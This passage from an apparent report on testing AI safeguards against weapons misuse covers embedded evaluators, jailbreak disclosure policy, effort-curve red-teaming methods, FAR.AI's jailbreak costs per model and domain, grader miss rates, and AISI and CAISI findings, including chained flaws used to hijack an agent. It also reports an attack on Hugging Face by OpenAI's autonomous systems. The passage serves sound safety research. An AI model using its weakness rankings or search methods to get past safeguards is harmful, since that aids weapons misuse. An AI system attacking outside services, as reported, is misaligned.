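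Researchers without an agreement get none of this help and may face penalties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Promises not to pursue people who report security flaws may not protect these researchers, because developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

### What the embedded assessors cover

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects OpenAI's promise to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The attack helps explain why most of the agreements that followed concern model misbehavior rather than misuse by customers.

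According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic is partnering with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of model safeguards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for METR and also named Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Given its specialism, SecureBio is likely to do some work on biological misuse.

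OpenAI's programme came a month later, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The company said the first assessments covered "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). "Safeguards" here mostly means ways of catching a model that works against its developer. None of the four assessors is assigned to test whether an outsider can jailbreak the public product to get help with a weapon.

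| Developer | Assessor | Main subject | Covers misuse safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Red teaming, alignment, model safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic | METR | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Not the focus of its published reviews of sabotage and AI research |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Whether models subvert their developers' control | No |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | No |
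| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No |

OpenAI's terms are also narrower than Anthropic's for METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The nonprofit says this is not "employee-like" access.

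Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

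Deep access could still help evaluators test safeguards against misuse, if misuse were in scope. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal tools might have noticed that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors.

### Money and personal ties

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. Anthropic does not pay it, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. However, METR discloses on its website that AI companies have given it free access to models.

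OpenAI is not paying Transluce for its pilot either, though it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. By contrast, Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture also earns money from helping businesses deploy AI. Whether Accenture meets Anthropic's standard depends on how much of its income comes to rely on the partnership. Goodfire may be even closer to OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

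Evaluators can be too close to a company without taking its money. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

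The last objection is the most serious for a release gate. People who know one another can still run an honest test, especially if they set the pass condition beforehand, but testers who expect to lose access after a bad result have a reason to soften their findings. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR itself said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

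Public funding would remove some of these conflicts, as would a levy on all developers, distributed by an independent body. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. It has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Who may publish, and who may redact

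Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories that it fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the categories include customer data, communications with lawyers and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

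These rights have already produced different results. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five of Anthropic's redactions and found them broadly acceptable. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with its main conclusions intact but without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason for the omissions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

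A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, again citing commercial sensitivity. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

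OpenAI's assessors also face restrictions on what they can publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at the company for four months, with the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.

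A safeguard test should be easier to publish than an assessment of a company's research, because the report doesn't have to print a jailbreak or explain how the developer trains its models. The public needs to know which version the testers attacked, how long they spent, what help they had, how they defined a break and whether they found one. A developer that wants credit for passing a test could agree before it begins to publish these facts, whatever the result.

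### The August 2026 case against current reporting rules

Many jailbreaks come from people with no such agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that these researchers often have nowhere safe to report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

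Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers to receive reports through the buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

Where bounties for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreaks do exist, participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the finder may not be free to warn that competitor. The two authors add that the agreements prevent researchers from telling governments.

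The developers then grade the severity of the reported flaws themselves, often with unpublished criteria. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to call a universal jailbreak narrow, or a serious one minor. Fear of lawsuits may strengthen this incentive, because a written record of a known flaw could help someone prove negligence.

Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from more freedom to publish, but the confidentiality terms are in the companies' own words. Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anyone who reads about a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it can use it, and Anthropic also wants to protect information about its computing resources and training. The danger of a working jailbreak justifies delaying publication, perhaps for a long time if the jailbreak works on several companies' models,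 but not permanently hiding that a break occurred. The danger is also a reason to tell other affected developers sooner.

Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies. The programme is unpaid and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

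Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to require confidentiality only for harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for governments and affected competitors. They also want published grading criteria, and an appeal to an independent expert when a developer grades flaws in its own systems. They propose that a separate organisation later receive the reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. Their model is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but developers can still choose not to take part.

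## Running the attacks and measuring the effort a break takes

A pass condition that sets a minimum effort for a break is only useful if testers can measure that effort. Clymer and colleagues propose drawing an effort curve for each tester, which plots requests answered against hours spent. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard uses a narrower and cheaper measure, the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak by combining attacks that are mostly public already.

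### From harmful requests to an effort curve

When experts write the list of harmful requests for a biological weapon, they should cover each stage of the work, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would. Some real questions are too dangerous to show to testers, so the developer may use safer stand-ins, but it then has to justify them, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse them just as thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards must not see the list, because they could train the classifiers on it, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how the safeguards handle other requests.

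The testers need at least the skills and resources of the threat actor. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and runs a bug bounty. Testers may use anything a novice attacker could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors may not own shares in the company.

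Testers can work through the requests in any order and word them however they like. A real attacker has less freedom because a project needs its answers in a certain order. Clymer and colleagues accept this difference because it leads the test to underestimate the safeguards, which is safer than overestimating them.

When testers think they have an answer, they submit it for a score from 0 to 1. The developer has to decide how much testers learn from submitting. In the most realistic version, they don't know the right answer and are heavily penalized for a wrong submission, much as an attacker would lose time by following bad instructions. Clymer and colleagues choose an easier version, in which testers see their score and can try again after five minutes. Anthropic used a similar rule in a bug bounty. A developer could also tell testers the correct answer in advance. This makes the attack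 easier still, but it deals with the problem that repeat testers will already know some of the answers.

Account bans need a separate test, because banning testers during the main test would leave them less time to search for jailbreaks and make the results vary more. Instead, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their total. To set the penalty, another team tries to regain access after a ban, despite the identity checks. Experts estimate how long illegal methods would take, since testers can't use them. The developer only has to set the penalty once for each set of identity checks.

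The developer also speeds up its repairs during the test. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice attacker can use at most three answers a day, so in normal use the daily repair might come before the attacker gets far. A tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list in an afternoon. To make the test comparable to normal use, the developer also retrains after every three requests a tester succeeds with.

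Here are invented results for one tester with a list of 12 requests. The ban team found that getting a new account takes 20 hours, so each ban adds that much to the tester's time.

| Hours spent attacking | Bans so far | Hours including bans | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 32 | 2 | 72 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 110 | 3 |
| 54 | 3 | 114 | 6 |
| 56 | 3 | 116 | 12 |

After 72 hours, the tester has a jailbreak that gets three answers. The developer's repair works, and the tester makes no progress for the next 38 hours. Then the tester finds another jailbreak, the repairs fail, and the last six answers take two hours.

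Dividing 116 hours by 12 requests gives an average of about ten hours per answer, which would mislead the developer because nobody could have got a single answer in ten hours. The curve shows that an attacker who needs three answers has to work for 72 hours, and one who needs all 12 has to work for 116.

The total also depends heavily on the ban penalty. If the ban team had been able to get a new account in one hour, the 116 hours would fall to 59. This is a realistic worry. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave argued that bans are currently weak because resellers make them cheap to get around.

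To estimate how much the safeguards reduce risk, the developer finally combines all its testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours anyone worked. Clymer and colleagues admit that extending the curves is difficult, and they prefer to keep testing continuously after release so that the developer has to guess less.

Each tester's curve is worth keeping because testers differ so much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a public attack competition in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. A developer that happened to hire ten people from the other three quarters would conclude that its safeguards were very strong.

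Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, as in some cyberattacks. They also leave open how to handle attacks that unfold faster than a developer can respond.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

A developer needs inside access and weeks of expert work to produce these curves. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI worked from outside, through the paid interfaces that ordinary software developers use. In the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, they ran the same attacks on the newest models from four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

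They used 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that didn't mention a harmful purpose but whose answers have little legitimate use. The other half stated the harmful aim openly. A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generated most of the requests, and two outside experts rated each technical question. The experts partly disagreed about the chemical and explosives questions, where harmful and industrial knowledge overlap the most.

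FAR.AI collected and adapted 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team then ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

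| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. The two methods ranked the weak spots of Grok and Gemini almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. This supports using a low-effort random search to compare models, but the number of breaks it finds is a poor measure of how exposed a model is to an experienced attacker.

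None of these differences would have been obvious from simply asking the models for help. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 answered none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Without an attack, Gemini therefore looked as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol. No model answered the openly harmful requests without a jailbreak, but with one, according to The Cognitive Revolution, getting answers to them was barely harder than getting answers to the technical requests.

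The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert's combinations had produced ten for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but produced none on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed as weak as before or got worse. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to mature. The line between harmful and legitimate questions is also clearer in biology than in chemistry. If Gleave's explanation is right, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind know how to harden a domain but haven't yet done it for the others.

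The Fable 5 result describes the model at the time of the test, and Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also had strong results with the models before these two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tested both and found no universal jailbreaks.

### What the dollar figures mean

The averages in the table are FAR.AI's search spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues explain in an appendix why this is a poor measure of what an attacker would pay. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so finding the next 62 cheaply wouldn't help much. Some of the 63 may also be small variations on the same idea.

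They therefore built a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. It multiplies four quantities:

> cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise the attacker continues to a total of 103 requests. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because that many requests can distinguish a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting the stronger one. If a share *s* of combinations passes the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + *s* × 95 attempts per combination.

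Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, and one in 50 combinations is universal. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, so 50 combinations take 875 attempts and cost about $44. If correcting for duplicates doubles that figure, the estimate is $88. Without the first check, the attacker would need 103 attempts for every combination, and the estimate would be $515.

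The actual estimates by domain are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The reported price of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the price of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, which is an average. The estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and must be sure it works is more than eight times higher. The announcement also described $58 as enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. But the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single domain, and it found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

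The correction for duplicates is also debatable. Ten versions of one trick are less worrying than ten different tricks, because a single fix might stop all ten versions. But an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool will find a jailbreak just as quickly whether the pool contains ten near-copies or ten unrelated jailbreaks. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might not include that one trick.

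These problems affect the amounts more than the ranking. When the team varied its assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest to break, with Gemini next. If the attacker skips the first check, Grok's median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925, and Gemini's from $393 to about $3,300. Where the search found no jailbreak, FAR.AI gives a statistical lower bound of $14,200. Finding one with this method would probably cost at least that much, if the method can find one at all.

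All of these figures leave out labour. They cover only the cost of querying the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which a team of specialists built. A novice with $30,000 could afford a $206 search many times over but might not be able to set it up. The figures are useful for comparing models, but it would be a mistake to compare them directly with an attacker's budget.

### When the grader misses a break

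A person or program has to decide whether each answer counts as a break. Researchers once checked whether an answer began by agreeing to help, but that check is less reliable now that developers train models to respond politely with harmless information, such as a list of licensed professionals. FAR.AI therefore used three automated graders. One judged whether the answer complied, another whether it was relevant to the request, and the third whether it contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. An answer counted as a break only if it passed all three.

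To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 answers themselves. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real breaks.

When graders miss breaks, safeguards look stronger than they are. With these error rates, graders would record a success rate of about 69% for a jailbreak that actually works on 90% of requests, which is below the 75% needed to count as universal. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

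The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of the real breaks. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, so the grading could account for some of the apparent strength in biology. It can't account for all of it, because ten jailbreaks reached 75% in biology on Grok 4.3. The graders probably miss fewer of the clear, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. The one-third estimate also comes from just 60 breaks.

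Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the graders missed similar shares of breaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. That is convincing for those two, but the miss rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is unknown, because their 200 answers in the human check contained no confirmed breaks. Reviewers first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as breaks, none of which the graders had flagged, but changed their minds about all five when they looked again without knowing the earlier verdicts. If experienced red-teamers can disagree with themselves about such cases, anyone running a release test on a strong model should expect disputes over the answers that decide the outcome.

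A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared scores for ten answers to each prompt. For most prompts the score didn't change, but for nearly one in five it ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who tries a jailbreak only once may record a failure when an attacker would succeed by asking again.

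Poor grading distorts effort curves too. If a tester's correct answer gets a low score, the tester keeps working on a request they have already solved, or abandons a method that works. The wasted hours then make the safeguards look harder to break than they are.

FAR.AI required three graders to agree, which made false accusations rare. That makes sense for a public ranking that names companies, but a release test should probably send an answer to a human expert if even one grader flags it. Checking those answers by hand is a small burden compared with releasing a model whose safeguards looked sound only because of a grading error.

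FAR.AI's graders also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Clymer and colleagues' scoring handles this better because it compares each answer with the unguarded model's, but FAR.AI had no unguarded versions of the four models. Findings on how much a jailbreak degrades a model vary widely. The Cognitive Revolution contrasts an ETH Zurich study, in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, with recent work at Anthropic that found almost no loss in newer models. Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making models less useful, which seems the safer assumption for current models.

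### The Minimal Standard and the attacks it leaves out

FAR.AI used its set of attacks as the basis for a proposed industry standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet Version 1.0, a model's safeguards must stop any known or easily found combination of attacks from the set from reliably getting actionable help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard.

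The argument for the standard is that other companies already stop these attacks with methods they have described publicly. FAR.AI recommends filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring the model's written reasoning and internal activity, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. A developer that fails could therefore improve without new research, though perhaps not quickly, since the strongest safeguards took more than a year of work.

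Passing shows much less, mainly because the test omits adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. FAR.AI left these out because they are expensive to run on hundreds of requests, though they can work well against the strongest models. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards. The 1,500 prepared attacks therefore found nothing on models that he believes an expert can break. A developer would be misusing the leaderboard result if it presented it as evidence that its safeguards withstand skilled attackers.

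The tests also covered only short chats. They didn't include models working as agents or check whether the companies would have noticed and banned an attacker.

The leaderboard also omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so attackers can choose weaker models than any it lists. FAR.AI had tested one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately in May. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. It plans to add such models to the leaderboard once it works out a fair standard for them.

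The standard may also become easier to pass without safeguards getting much better. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses, but a developer can now train its classifiers on those attacks. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues hide the requests from the people who build the safeguards. FAR.AI plans to update the standard and will need new attacks each time for a pass to mean the same thing.

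The Minimal Standard would work well as an early check in a release gate. A model that can be broken for $58 isn't ready for an expert red team, and the developer can find that out in about a week.

### Hours, dollars, queries and success rates

Most published results use the success rate, the share of attacks or requests that succeed. It is easy to calculate and compare, but it doesn't measure the attacker's effort. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often it answers harmless ones. The index is useful for a company choosing a model, and it penalises developers who block everything, but it doesn't measure how long a persistent attacker would need to break the safeguards.

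Gray Swan comes closer by estimating the chance that one attempt produces a break. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. The rates are low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, 50 attempts would produce at least one break about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and systems ban attackers, so this is only a rough guide. The rates also cover single breaks, which fall far short of a universal jailbreak.

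Success rates can also depend on the model's settings. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that how well a model resisted the same attacks changed with the standing instructions that give it its personality. A rate measured in the default setting may therefore miss weaknesses that appear when a business customises the model.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, describe one model that complies immediately and another that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten queries, the attack success rate is 100% for both. Counting queries adds some information about effort, but some queries take more effort than others.

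They instead count computation, meaning all the arithmetic operations that the attack, the target model and the grader perform. They plot the share of requests broken against the computation used, which gives a curve much like Clymer and colleagues' but with computation in place of human hours. They then read off the curve how much computation it takes to break half the requests.

Researchers tried three automated attacks on ten small models. On one model without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten queries, so the success rate alone would not have distinguished them. But to succeed on half the requests, the attack that used the most computation needed more than six times as much as the one that used the least.

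The curves also showed which attacks a defence stops. Between the smallest and largest models in one family, the computation needed for the most compute-intensive attack rose 20-fold. For the least intensive attack, it rose less than threefold and the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, so an attacker would use that one. Extra safety training on another model made it slightly harder to break with the least intensive attack but much easier with the most intensive, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Within that safety-trained model, some kinds of harm took about five times as much computation to unlock as others, so an overall figure could hide a weak domain.

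Ehghaghi and colleagues worked with models far smaller than the ones companies sell. They allowed at most ten queries, used a small model as the grader and left out attacks that adapt to a specific defence. It is also hard for outsiders to measure effort by computation on commercial models, because companies don't publish how large those models are. This measure also leaves out human work, which may be the largest part of the effort needed to break a strong safeguard.

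A cost in dollars is easier to understand and can include both computing and wages, but prices change. If a company halves what it charges per query, its model becomes cheaper to attack even though its safeguards are the same.

Hours of skilled work are probably the best main unit for a release test aimed at novices. They match how Clymer and colleagues define a serious attempt, and testers can add them to the delay from bans and compare them with the time a developer needs to notice an attack. But as AI does more of the searching, hours will measure less of the effort. A safeguard that once took a person 100 hours to break might take ten hours of their time and a large computing bill.

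A test report should therefore give each tester's hours, the number of queries, the money spent and the tools used. This would be a reasonable start on the standard reporting that *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends. Testers already have this information in their logs, and readers who prefer a different unit could convert the figures themselves.

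## What safety institutes have found

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, but its experts now needed hours instead of minutes to break the strongest safeguards. Both results appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. How reassuring they are depends on which models AISI attacked, what kinds of request it tested, and what the developers did with the findings.

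### Simple attacks in 2024

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested five language models from major labs, all already publicly available, and it identified them by colour instead of name. It tested the safeguards of four of the models.

The testers took harmful questions from a public benchmark and from a private set about dangerous capabilities. When they asked the questions directly, most models usually refused, although the Green model complied with up to 28% of the private questions. The testers then built one basic attack for each model. They tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on different ones, so tailoring the attack to particular questions could not produce a high score. With five tries per question, every model complied at least once with almost every question.

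An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent tries on 99% of questions. The finding therefore means that a user willing to try a few times could get past these safeguards, but not that the safeguards failed on every try.

AISI also checked whether the attacks made the models less accurate by asking harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attacks. Accuracy hardly fell, so the models were probably also answering many of the harmful questions correctly.

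The models were already on the market, so no launch depended on these tests. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings for its model, but did not report what any developer changed. It said that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

The institute was already trying to get earlier access to models. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), AISI had tested one unnamed frontier model before the developer deployed it. In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models together. AISI published their joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

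### Repairs during the 2025 tests

In 2025, AISI's work with developers became a cycle in which AISI attacked safeguards and developers fixed them. AISI sent OpenAI a dozen or more reports about the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and gave its classifiers extra training where they were weak. AISI also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, using both manual and automated attacks. OpenAI used these as a test set to measure whether the monitors were improving.

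Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. AISI found configuration errors that let harmful content into or out of the system without triggering moderation. Even a skilled team that attacked only the classifiers would have missed these errors, because the harmful content bypassed the classifiers.

OpenAI described this work as continuous and not tied to any one launch. It released both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 during the work, and did not separate the fixes it made before each release from those it made afterwards. The company had also run three other testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, so AISI found these problems in safeguards that had already been tested heavily.

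AISI did similar work with Anthropic. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in his talk that AISI had found attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, reported them and helped fix them. He did not say how many attacks there were or how long they took.

CAISI tested ChatGPT agent against a different threat, in which an attacker takes control of someone else's agent instead of asking it for harmful information. An attacker may want this control because the agent can operate a computer and use websites where its user has logged in. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product.

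CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

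This case is relevant to how testers grade their findings, although it was not a jailbreak that gave a user harmful help. If CAISI had reported each flaw separately, OpenAI could reasonably have called both minor. The team needed expertise in both software security and AI to see that the flaws were dangerous together.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The Trends Report's best-known result compares two models released six months apart. An AISI expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

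AISI credits the general improvement to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That phrase makes the result sound more general than it is. AISI compared two systems and named neither, so readers cannot tell whether the newer one replaced the older one or came from a different company. The result also comes from biology, one of the most heavily defended domains.

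The two times also measure different kinds of work. The older model was broken by an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes were spent finding and applying it. For the newer model, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the newer model's developer had dealt with known attacks, but weaker evidence of how long the safeguards would protect the public once a new attack was circulating.

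AISI's expert needed seven hours to break the better model. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, an attempt at misuse is serious if it lasts at least two weeks. A similarly skilled attacker would have broken the model on the first day of such an attempt, so its safeguards may have been adequate against novices but not against skilled attackers.

AISI cautions that this comparison measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it. Across its tests generally, however, AISI says that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

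### Differences between domains, companies and models

The same model can be harder to jailbreak in one domain than in another. Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests covered by its special safeguards, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers build some classifiers for a narrow list of dangers, and those classifiers don't protect against requests outside it.

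This helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A developer can truthfully report strong results for biological weapons on launch day, while users post toxic answers from the same model on social media. A release gate should therefore not count a pass in biology as a pass in any other domain. Even within a single domain, AISI found gaps in coverage, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

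The strength of safeguards also varies between companies. Some of the latest models at the time of Davies's talk took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. AISI says the difference usually depends on how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it protects with its best ones. FAR.AI later found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

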